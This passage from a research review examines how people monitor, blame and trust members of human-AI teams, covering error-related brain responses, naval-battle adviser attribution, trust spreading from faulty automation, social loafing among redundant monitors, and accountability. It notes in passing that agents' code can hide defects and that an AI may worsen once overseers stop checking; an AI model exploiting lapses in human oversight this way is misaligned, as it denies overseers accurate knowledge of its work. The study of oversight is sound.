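|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| Individual goals | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Sharing a goal more than doubled how much participants slowed down after a partner's errors, and whether the partner was a human or a computer made no significant difference. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, favoured "no difference" by about four to one. Participants who slowed down more after the human's errors also tended to slow down more after the computer's.

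How much people slowed after a partner's error with a shared goal did not predict how much they slowed with individual goals. With individual goals, people who slowed more had more activity in a brain area associated with the capture of attention. With a shared goal, slowing was associated with activity in areas that other studies link to deliberate control of action. Musco and colleagues infer that an irrelevant error merely distracts people, whereas an error that threatens a shared goal leads them to prepare a remedy. However, the participants could not remedy the error, because the partner had already played the wrong note.

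The shared-goal effect could have another cause. In the shared condition, a single coloured cue stood for the whole melody, while in the individual condition each player's note had its own cue. A wrong first note may disrupt someone who is recalling a melody as a unit, whether or not any points are at stake.

Activity in brain areas that monitor actions rose after errors by both partners, and the size of the increase did not depend significantly on the goal or the partner. But from the pattern of activity across these areas, a pattern-recognition program correctly identified whether a human or a computer had erred in 70.8% of cases when the goal was shared and 58.3% when it wasn't. With two brain images from each person, that is 34 and 28 correct out of 48. Only the higher figure was significantly better than chance, but a gap of six images is weak evidence that sharing a goal mattered.

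Neither partner was actually human. The same software produced both partners' notes, and participants had only been told that a person controlled the hand. When Musco and colleagues asked how far they had believed this, the median answer was 54.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment therefore compares beliefs about a partner, and those beliefs were rather weak, so it could have missed a real difference. However, in a similar earlier experiment, the researchers found that people's belief in the story did not affect how they adjusted to errors.

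Other behavioural results are mixed. Musco and colleagues report that most previous studies found similar adjustments after human and machine errors. But Pfister, Weller and Kunde (2020) found closer monitoring after social errors than after nonsocial ones, even though physically identical events signalled both. They found no such difference for unexpected delays. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2025) report in *To err is human* that people's brain responses differed between interactions with human partners and interactions with machines.

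People seem to track a machine's errors even when they compete against it. *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, a 2025 conference abstract by Perez-Osorio, describes an experiment in which people did a flanker task and also watched an algorithm do it. Some collected points together with the algorithm, and others competed against it. Brain responses showed that both groups tracked the algorithm's errors. Those who competed were faster and made fewer errors of their own.

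Perez-Osorio concludes that working with or against an AI produces brain activity similar to that seen with humans. The experiment as described had no human partner, so the comparison depends on other studies, whose results do not all agree. Czeszumski and colleagues cite one study of human partners in which a partner's errors produced the observed-error negativity only when the two people were cooperating.

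### When nobody knows who is right

Errors were obvious in the arrow and melody tasks, but when people disagree with an AI they work with, they often don't know which of them is wrong. In an experiment on this situation, 34 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, over 560 trials. Just after each judgement, they saw what they believed was an AI's independent answer, but the researchers had programmed it to disagree with them 25% of the time.

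Disagreement produced a dip in voltage at about 300 milliseconds and then a longer positive response, much like the pattern that follows an observed error. But the participants were right only about half the time, no better than chance. If the disagreements fell at random, the AI was also right about half the time whether or not it agreed with the participant, so the participants' brains were responding to disagreement that gave them no information about whether the AI had made a mistake.

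Participants also rated the AI's reliability after every 28 faces. Changes in these ratings were associated with brain activity while participants were looking at a face, before the AI's answer appeared. The researchers suggest that participants may have drawn on their confidence in their own judgements when they rated the AI. If radiologists do the same, one who is confident in a wrong judgement could lower their rating of the AI even when it is correct.

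This result limits what an overseer can learn by asking people who work with an AI how often it errs. Their ratings may reflect how often the AI disagreed with them and how confident they felt at the time. An outside overseer could check the ratings against verified cases, but those cases would be a better source of information than the ratings.

### From a brain response to oversight

Participants in most of these experiments knew what their partner was supposed to do. The pianists had memorised the other part, and the people in the scanner saw a cue that indicated the partner's correct note. A quality lead who reads no scans has no such knowledge, and a developer who directs coding agents may know what the program should do without knowing what each agent should write. Loehr and colleagues explain the pianists' equal responses by saying that they could predict both parts equally well. That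 explanation gives little reason to expect equal responses from someone who can't predict the partner's answers.

Errors were also much more common than they would be in most workplaces. In the scanner, half of the partner's notes were wrong. In the striped-pattern experiment by Czeszumski and colleagues, the researchers adjusted the difficulty until participants were right only about half the time. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* points out that people usually supervise highly reliable systems, which make too few errors for the standard averaging method. The duet experiment had 48 altered notes in each condition. If an AI misreads 10% of scans, researchers would have to record a radiologist reading about 480 scans to collect as many errors, and far more to compare missed bleeds with false alarms.

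Averaging also hides any errors the person failed to register, which would be the ones that mattered for an overseer. A clear average response to 48 errors could come from strong responses to half of them and none to the rest.

Lapses are likely in long, quiet work. The review cites an experiment in which the feedback-related negativity was smaller while people's minds were wandering. Participants in these studies had something to do every few seconds, unlike most people who supervise. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) came closer to real work in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, which studied people supervising a simulated automated system for avoiding conflicts. But those people watched the system as it acted, whereas an auditor or a manager usually sees the work after it is finished.

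An overseer who registers an error still has to attribute it to the right member, remember it and act on it. Attribution was easy in the duet because the wrong note sounded in one player's part. It becomes much less reliable when people see a bad result only after several members have acted. The responses measured in these experiments are over within a second, so they can't show whether participants could remember, at the end of the session, how many mistakes they and their partner had each made. An overseer needs something like that count to decide whether to retrain a radiologist or replace an AI.

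A quality lead who receives only signed diagnoses also cannot detect errors that the final diagnosis masks, whereas the pianists heard their partner's wrong notes even when the harmony was intact.

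## When a team fails, can people tell who caused it, and whom do they blame?

An overseer who learns that a week of work has gone badly has to work out which decision caused the failure, and several members may have made decisions along the way. She may correct the wrong member, or identify the right one and then distrust the others as well. If she can't find the cause, her organisation may still expect her to say who is responsible.

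Researchers have studied distrust and blame far more than whether people identify the right cause. Their participants played games, watched gauges or read short stories about mistakes at work, and almost none were outside overseers.

### A naval battle with two AI advisers

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) put people in command of one side in a simulated naval battle. Each side had an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to defend their carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommended a number for defence, and another, OffenseAI, recommended a number for attack. Each adviser had information only about its own region, and the player could ignore both. The player was a working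 member of the team because they took advice and made the decisions.

The score depended on how much damage each carrier suffered. When the battle ended, the screen showed the final score, or zero if the score was negative. A player who saw a zero knew that the battle had gone badly, but not which of up to 14 numbers had been the mistake.

Thirty people took part. The researchers excluded four, three of whom had played a version with six identical battles, and analysed the other 26. Each played two practice games and then six that counted. Half of the players also saw how confident each adviser was, but the researchers analysed both groups together.

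To find out what players changed between games, Parakh and Feigh labelled the strategy used in each game. They called it risk-seeking if the player sent most aircraft to attack, and loss-averse if the player kept most for defence. They divided the balanced strategies in between by when the player launched the defenders and the attack. An aircraft lasted only two minutes after launch, and players scored highest when they launched defenders late and a few at a time. DefenseAI recommended launching several defenders together as soon as the enemy arrived, which was a worse strategy. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, but according to Parakh and Feigh the timing of the attack made less difference to the score. On their account, a player who lost after following both advisers would have gained most by overruling DefenseAI.

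Many players changed the attack instead. After a bad result, those who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and so the wrong adviser. They compare this to the "credit assignment problem" in reinforcement learning, where a program rewarded only at the end of a long sequence of actions has to work out which of them earned the reward.

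These are the main tests. A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if there were no real effect.

| What the researchers tested | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the effect of a bad result on changes of overall strategy depended on the starting strategy | χ² = 11.85 | 0.008 |
| Whether a bad result affected changes in attack timing, when the defensive strategy stayed the same | χ² = 9.18 | 0.002 |
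| Whether it did so when players could also move between balanced defensive strategies | χ² = 8.01 | 0.005 |
| Whether players became more loss-averse after scores of −4 or below than after +4 or above | U = 547 | 0.043 |
| Whether they did so after scores of −1 or below than after +1 or above | U = 1582 | 0.135 |

### Did the players correct the wrong thing?

The tests with the smallest p-values may not have measured changes at all. They come from a regression model, and readers can work out the number of games behind each coefficient from its size and standard error, including for the test with a χ² of 8.01.

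| Result of the game | Player attacked early | Player attacked late |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 16 | 6 |
| Good | 8 | 17 |

An ordinary test of whether timing and result are related in this table also gives 8.01. But the table seems to include players who kept their timing in the next game as well as those who changed it. The same arithmetic for overall strategy gives at least 119 transitions between games. The 26 players, with six games each, had only 130 chances to change, and Parakh and Feigh say that many did not, so the count must include players who kept their strategy. If the timing table also includes players who did not change, the test shows that early attacks were associated with bad results, but not that bad results led players to stop attacking early.

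Players may still have behaved as Parakh and Feigh describe, because their plot of the raw transitions also shows that shifts to later attacks were common after bad games. But the table makes those shifts look more reasonable. Players had attacked early in 16 of the 22 bad games and in only 8 of the 25 good ones, so players who attacked later after a bad game were moving towards the timing that went with good results. This doesn't prove that late attacks win battles, since better players may have done several things right at once, but it weakens the claim that players were adjusting something of little importance.

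Even a useless change would not clearly show what a player believed. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so a player who has just lost badly may hold aircraft back out of caution, without any idea which adviser was wrong. The comparison of extreme scores, which does measure changes, fits this explanation, but it only just reached significance and treats several games by one person as independent. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and so kept aircraft in reserve, which would mean they identified the problem correctly but chose the wrong remedy.

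The difficulty of the battles also varied in a fixed order. Players usually lost the hard battles, and the battle after a hard one was always easier. Players who changed tactics after a defeat could therefore have been responding to the new battle rather than to the defeat.

Nobody in the experiment received immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment can't show that delayed feedback caused the players' mistakes. Players also got some feedback during the battle, because a leaderboard displayed both sides' scores throughout. A more direct test would give half the players feedback after every decision and ask all of them which adviser had let them down. Parakh and Feigh already have some of the data for this. After every game, players rated their trust in each adviser and answered questions about incorrect suggestions, but the researchers have not yet analysed those answers.

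### One faulty machine among several

Suppose an overseer of four AI agents does know which one failed. Each agent completes 100 tasks. Three make no mistakes and the fourth gets 40 wrong. The overseer has time to check 100 tasks. If she distrusts only the faulty agent, she can check all of its work and find all 40 errors. If she treats the four as a single system that is right 90% of the time and spreads her checks evenly, she will find about ten.

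Psychologists call it *component-specific trust* when people trust each part of a system separately, and *system-wide trust* when they trust or distrust all the parts together. Early research found component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes a 1990s study in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of the plant's three subsystems sometimes failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

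Keller and Rice (2009) found the opposite in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. They had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate rather than judge each separately. Later experiments started from Keller and Rice's journal article on the subject, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009).

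With two gauges, a faulty aid makes up half of the system, so general distrust is understandable. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments in which the faulty aid made up a smaller share. One used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. The other used eight gauges, one of which had an aid that was 70% reliable in some conditions. The faulty aid still affected how people treated the good ones, and in the eight-gauge experiment false alarms did more damage than misses.

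Rice and colleagues then ran two online studies with imagined failures. In the first, 94 Americans imagined a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had blamed faulty automation. Everyone rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens from −3 to +3. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that its low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. They rated the light and four other devices, including the brakes.

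In both studies, a failure greatly reduced average trust across the five devices. That average includes the device that failed, so the main test doesn't show how far trust in the other four fell. In a separate analysis, people who felt more negatively about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that still worked. Age, gender, income and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss.

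A passenger who doubts the autopilot because the oxygen masks dropped may be reasoning well, since the same airline maintains both and the passenger has no other evidence about either. The people who watched gauges had less reason to doubt the good aids, because they could see them performing perfectly. Overseers of AI agents may be in either position. If four agents run on the same underlying model, an error by one is some evidence that the others would make it too, whereas an error by an agent from a different company is weaker evidence.

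### Attempts to help people tell machines apart

Researchers have tried to make people judge each machine on its own record. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Walliser and others that gave participants feedback on how each component performed. People trusted the components to different degrees, but the faulty one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and others gave four drones different colours, wing shapes and sizes, but a faulty drone still lowered trust in the others.

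Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Every assistant worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living-room lights responded correctly only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure and named the room. After each block of rounds, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

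| Average trust | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty in the second block) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

When students heard four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room. When they heard one, it changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the working rooms rose, so distrust did not spread to them. Students who heard one voice ended up trusting the working rooms about 44 points more than the faulty one, compared with 18 points for students who heard four. By that measure, the single voice helped students tell the rooms apart.

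Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these students may instead have been learning how reliable the good rooms were. Average trust had been below 50 when everything worked, which left plenty of room for it to rise. Both groups used the faulty automation less, and the number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used each room's automation.

Workload may explain why some people judge each machine separately and others don't. The students had one easy task and no time limit. People in the experiments that found system-wide trust often had a second task or a deadline, and may have had little attention left to track each machine. Experience could also matter. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies of this kind lasted more than one session, and those three are among the few that found component-specific trust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms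 sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced fighter pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones. An overseer who has supervised the same agents for a year may therefore do better than an undergraduate who has used an aid for half an hour, but someone who takes over a new group of agents may not.

All of these people used the automation or supervised it while it ran. In most of the experiments, they received clear evidence of which machine had failed. People can therefore come to distrust the whole system even when they know exactly which aid failed.

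### When the team includes a person

Recent work on AI has found that distrust spreads in the same way. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which one algorithm's poor predictions made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another, participants who watched an AI member of a group behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general. Distrust spread less strongly to other people when the harmful member was human.

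When a human expert makes a mistake, people seem to lose trust in the expert but not in the AI or the team. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked participants to evaluate a technician whose advice they depended on. In the 219 cases where an AI supported the technician, a mistake by the technician lowered all three ratings of trust in the technician but had no significant effect on any rating of trust in the AI or the team. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) similarly found that an adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser. It made no significant difference whether the AI stayed out, intervened on its own initiative or only reacted.

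The study found no significant effect on the AI's ratings, but there may still have been one. The participants were also closer to clients deciding whether to rely on an adviser again than to overseers. Still, the results suggest an asymmetry that matters in a mixed team. An overseer who sees a radiologist's mistake may revise her opinion of that radiologist alone, while one who sees an AI's mistake may also revise her opinion of the hospital's other AI systems.

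### Blame when the cause is unknown

The bank scenarios that Nyilasy and colleagues used in four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, did not indicate which member of the lending team was at fault. In some scenarios the team had discriminated against applicants, and in others it had lent people more than they could repay. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human. When both team members were human, higher numbers meant more responsibility for the participant or for the employee named first in the scenario.

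| Study | Whom the participant judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
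| 4 | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

With an AI teammate, the human's share was 7 to 13 points higher. (For serious harm, the article's summary gives a difference of 14.2 points, based on an average of 65.6, but its main text gives the average as 64.6, which fits the reported overall effect.) The severity of the harm made no significant difference. In the minor-harm version, the team assigned wrong file numbers, which forced colleagues to work overtime.

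In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI took more of the responsibility than people with a human colleague did, but still slightly less than half. In the fourth study, participants were also easier on themselves than on an employee called Jo. Someone who judges from outside the team, as an external overseer would, gives the human nearly two-thirds of the responsibility.

Participants also disagreed more when an AI was involved. In the serious-harm version of the second study, the standard deviation, or how widely answers spread around the average, was 22.7 with an AI teammate and 10.8 with a human one. Most people who judged two humans apparently stayed close to an even split. The average of 65 among those who judged a human and an AI combines widely differing opinions about who should answer for the error.

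### Why would an AI teammate make the human more responsible?

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see the AI as having less *autonomy*, meaning less freedom to choose what to do. An AI works within instructions and limits that people have set. The human therefore looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision, so people hold the human responsible.

In the second study, participants also rated the two members' relative autonomy on a similar scale. They rated the human at about 70 to 72 when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when the teammate was another human. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through another variable. Of the 12.2-point shift in responsibility, 5.3 points were associated with perceived autonomy and 6.8 were not.

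This is suggestive, but the researchers never varied how much autonomy the AI had. Participants also rated responsibility before autonomy, so those who held the employee responsible may then have rated the employee as more autonomous to be consistent. In a stronger test, researchers would tell some participants that the AI could approve loans without review and others that the employee had to follow its recommendations. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that such conditions might reverse the effect.

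They also tested two other explanations. People might accept responsibility because working with an AI threatens their self-worth, but participants with an AI teammate did not report significantly more of this threat. People might also hold an AI less responsible because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did think this, but it did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The researchers did not preregister the studies (publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses in advance), which leaves more room for choices that favour a result. However, they have published their data and code, and the effect appeared in four separate samples. The greater limitation is that every scenario concerned bank loans and an imaginary mistake, so nobody had to punish an employee or risk punishment by accepting responsibility.

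Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split of responsibility as correct because the scenario gives no reason to favour either side. But if the employee had the authority to overrule the AI, an uneven split is not necessarily a bias, since the employee may have failed in a duty to check even if the AI made the original error. Because the studies asked about responsibility, a participant could sensibly give the employee 65 points without believing that the employee caused the failure.

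### Does the human or the machine get more blame?

Other research suggests that people are quick to blame machines. Nyilasy and colleagues cite studies in which people lost confidence in algorithms after seeing them err, and research on customers' anger at chatbots. They also cite a 2024 review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff for the finding that people blame an AI more than a human for the same error.

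The findings disagree partly because participants were asked different questions. Comparing a chatbot's mistake with a sales clerk's means judging two separate incidents, each with one possible culprit. In the loan studies, participants had to divide responsibility for a single incident between an AI and a human. A person could think an AI's mistake is worse than a human's and still think an employee working beside the AI should have stopped it.

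Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied shared control between a person and a machine by asking people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

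These results fit together if people base blame on evidence about who erred when they have it. A participant who knows that only the car made a mistake can blame the car. When both drivers erred, or when the story about the bank doesn't reveal who did, the evidence doesn't show whom to blame, and people may rely on their beliefs about who was in charge. The mock jurors who heard about a missed abnormality also judged the radiologist more harshly when they knew that the AI had detected it, because they then knew that the AI had been right and that the radiologist had a warning.

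The machine's role could also matter. A customer who deals with a chatbot may see no employee who could have corrected it, whereas the loan officer was visibly part of the team. If perceived autonomy matters as much as Nyilasy and colleagues think, people should blame an AI more when it acts without approval than when it only makes recommendations. That prediction is plausible, but their studies did not test it.

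People may divide responsibility differently depending on whether the result is good or bad. Parakh and Feigh cite a 2025 study by Brailsford and others in which people tended to share responsibility for good results but assign bad ones to a single party, which was not consistently the human or the AI.

How a study asks about blame can also create an apparent conflict. If participants use one slider to divide blame between the employee and the AI, every extra point for the employee is a point less for the AI, and the manager who chose the AI and the company that built it receive no blame. Separate ratings would let a participant blame all of them heavily. Trust differs from blame because it concerns future behavior. A bank could hold its loan officer responsible for an error and still stop using the AI.

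Whom an outside overseer blames probably depends most on the information available to her. A quality lead who sees only a wrong final diagnosis is much like the people who read about the bank, and may lean towards blaming the radiologist before she knows what the AI contributed. If she can see that the AI missed the bleed first, she has at least some evidence about the AI. She may also have a stake that no participant in these studies had. If she recommended buying the AI, it would suit her better if the radiologist were at fault.

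## What makes overseers check individual contributions, or stop checking them?

A record of who erred helps an overseer only if she reads it, but reading it takes time and she usually has other work. In experiments, people checked a machine more when they expected feedback on their own monitoring, and less when they believed a partner was checking the same machine. Workload and the machine's past reliability also seem to matter, though those results are less consistent. Nearly all the participants were working members of the team, who supervised a machine alongside other tasks or inspected the same items it did.

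### Two people watching one machine

Organisations that run dangerous machinery often have two people monitor it. If each misses one failure in ten, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only one in a hundred. But people who know that someone else is doing the same job may put in less effort. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, and it is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what.

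In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured this in a simulated chemical plant. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, ordered chemicals and changed coolant while supervising an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and its planned action. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on two raw readings. If they didn't click on anything for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner was supervising the same system and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

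People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, two partners checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each had kept checking at the solo rate, independently of the other, they would have checked about 137. The second person therefore added about 13 checked diagnoses, roughly half of the expected 25.

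That experiment measured checking but not error detection, because the automation never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that measured both. Participants again had several tasks. One was to monitor and cross-check an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners understood that only the team's performance would be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback after the experiment.

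Partners who expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and detected 25% fewer automation failures. Together, they performed no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their teams benefited from having two people monitoring.

The promised feedback was about the human monitors, not the automation. The result is therefore a reason to record what each overseer checks, but it doesn't show that recording each AI's errors would make anyone more diligent. Expecting feedback was enough to make people monitor better. They can't have learned from the feedback itself, because it was due only after they had finished.

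Surprisingly, the loafing pairs did no better than one person. Two people who each find 25% fewer failures than someone working alone should still find more between them, unless the person working alone finds at least 89%. Either the solo monitors were close to that level, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the pairs' advantage.

Adding more monitors could make oversight less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* cites a theoretical calculation by Sagan (2004) in which loafing reduces individual reliability by about 15% with each new person. Teams of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but larger teams would eventually be less reliable.

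### Inspecting after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a machine. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they spent on it.

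One group worked alone. The other group double-checked boards that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected first and that had red marks around the defects. The robot only imitated an inspection, and the researchers had prepared the marks. Every defect in the first 240 images was marked, but five defects in the last 80 were not.

People working alone and people working after the robot both uncovered about 90% of each image, and both groups sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, but the statistical comparison covered only the first 240 images, before the robot missed anything. However, people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five unmarked defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

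The second group kept moving the square across the board, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that they paid less attention to what it revealed and so looked at defects without properly seeing them. They rated their own effort as high, and no lower than the other group rated theirs. A manager who judged these inspectors by their logs or their own accounts would have found nothing wrong.

The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The researchers analysed 42 people, and the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which can detect only worse performance with the robot. A two-sided test would give about 0.067. The researchers predicted the direction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible.

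Causes other than loafing are also possible. People working alone had searched 240 images for defects themselves, while the others had not seen any unmarked defects. The others therefore had less practice at finding defects and little reason to expect unmarked ones. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people often miss targets that rarely appear, even when they search alone.

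In an earlier study by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), described by Cymek and colleagues, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Having a partner did not change how many bags people filled or how many they filled incorrectly, although people working with the robot tended to report the least effort.

### Does a reliable partner make people stop checking?

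Cymek later ran a very similar test with human partners. Fifty-seven people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E. Some worked alone, some inspected first, and some inspected second and saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. As in the robot study, the marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then disappeared, leaving nine targets unmarked in the last quarter.

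| Average result | Worked alone | Inspected first | Inspected second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, and they found about as many of the unmarked targets. First inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, seemed to take more time than people working alone, though this difference just missed significance. If the difference is real, expecting a colleague to see one's marks may have much the same effect as being promised individual feedback. In a companion experiment where second inspectors saw no marks, neither inspector reduced their effort.

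Cymek also describes a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey with quite different results. Second inspectors who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings, and who had other tasks to do at the same time, checked much less and missed more defects. They put no more effort into the task for which they alone were responsible, which suggests that they were not moving their effort to where it was needed.

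Mistakes by a partner seem to keep people checking. In another experiment that Cymek reviews, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a simulated inspection of copper parts, the researchers told some participants that the first inspector was highly experienced. That inspector actually found only 66% of the flaws. These participants detected as many flaws as those told nothing about the inspector's experience, presumably because they could see that the inspector missed some.

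Developers who direct AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment in which people overlooked hidden defects in agents' code, a visible failure could prompt participants to look more closely again, though the effect did not always last.

It makes sense to check a reliable partner less. But an AI can get worse after its overseer stops checking, and she may stop too early if the joint result hides the AI's errors.

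*Idle Minds* (2025) reports experiments in which the effect of AI on how much people loafed varied with their sense that an AI was present and their confidence in their own knowledge. A confident radiologist and an unsure one might therefore respond differently to the same AI partner.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Overseers also answer to superiors, who may judge them in different ways. A hospital director could ask the quality lead to justify how she concluded that the AI is safe (*process accountability*), or judge her by the department's rate of wrong diagnoses (*outcome accountability*). If she answers only for the error rate, she can skip reviewing the AI's first readings as long as that rate is acceptable.

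In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that people who expected to be judged on their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. People who expected to be judged on results showed no such improvement, and their judgements became noisier. Plausibly, having to defend a method encourages people to examine their evidence, while worrying about a result doesn't help them see how to improve it.

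Later experiments limit this conclusion. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability helped when people could add up separate clues to reach an answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Judging a human-AI team seems closer to the second kind of task, because how much an AI's error matters depends on what the radiologist does with it.

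In a much larger study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their results, their process, or a mixture of the two. People accountable for results made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did more to help people share useful knowledge, and the mixture retained some of the benefits of each.

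Forecasters could learn about their own judgement from results because each forecast was made by one person and could eventually be checked against events. Many overseers lack this advantage. When a team makes a wrong diagnosis, the quality lead can learn much less from it about which member to correct. Being held accountable for outcomes could still lead her to open the records if the error rate rose and she thought they would help her reduce it.

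The study closest to oversight of a machine is *Accountability and Automation Bias*, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Accountability for results therefore improved monitoring in this case, probably because checking the aid against the other instruments was an obvious way to do better.

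None of these experiments tested whether accountability makes an outside overseer check each team member separately. Process accountability might have that effect if the overseer's superior asked what the AI and the radiologist had each contributed. If the superior asked only whether she had followed the review procedure, she could comply by opening every case, while paying no more attention than the students who moved a square across circuit boards.

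### Good results give less reason to look

People also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) calls this *outcome bias*. In one of its cases, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life if it succeeded, but it killed 8% of patients. Participants judged the decision more favourably when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the patient had died. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect such evaluations generally thought that they should not.

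Outcomes are sometimes useful evidence. If the quality lead doesn't know what a radiologist saw on a scan, a wrong diagnosis is a reason to suspect that the radiologist read it badly. Baron and Hershey gave participants the information the physician had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the outcome.

If a good result makes the decisions behind it look sound, an overseer has less reason to examine them and may review only the cases that went wrong, though Baron and Hershey did not study which records people open. Reviewing only those cases would badly distort her picture of the members. If the overseer of the hypothetical Team A opened only the records of its 68 wrong diagnoses, she would see half of the AI's errors and none of the radiologist's corrections. She would see the radiologist fail in every record, even though the radiologist prevents more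 errors than she causes.

Reviewing a random sample of cases, including good ones, avoids this distortion. But an overseer with too much work may find it hard to justify spending time on many cases where nothing went wrong.

### More contributions than anyone can check

Suppose a developer directs three AI agents, each agent delivers four pieces of work an hour, and checking one piece properly takes five minutes. Checking everything takes 60 minutes for every hour of the agents' work, which is all the time she has. With six agents, or three that work twice as fast, she can properly check at most half of the work. If the agents' work goes into one program, testing that program may take little longer than before, so this becomes quicker relative to checking each piece as the team grows.

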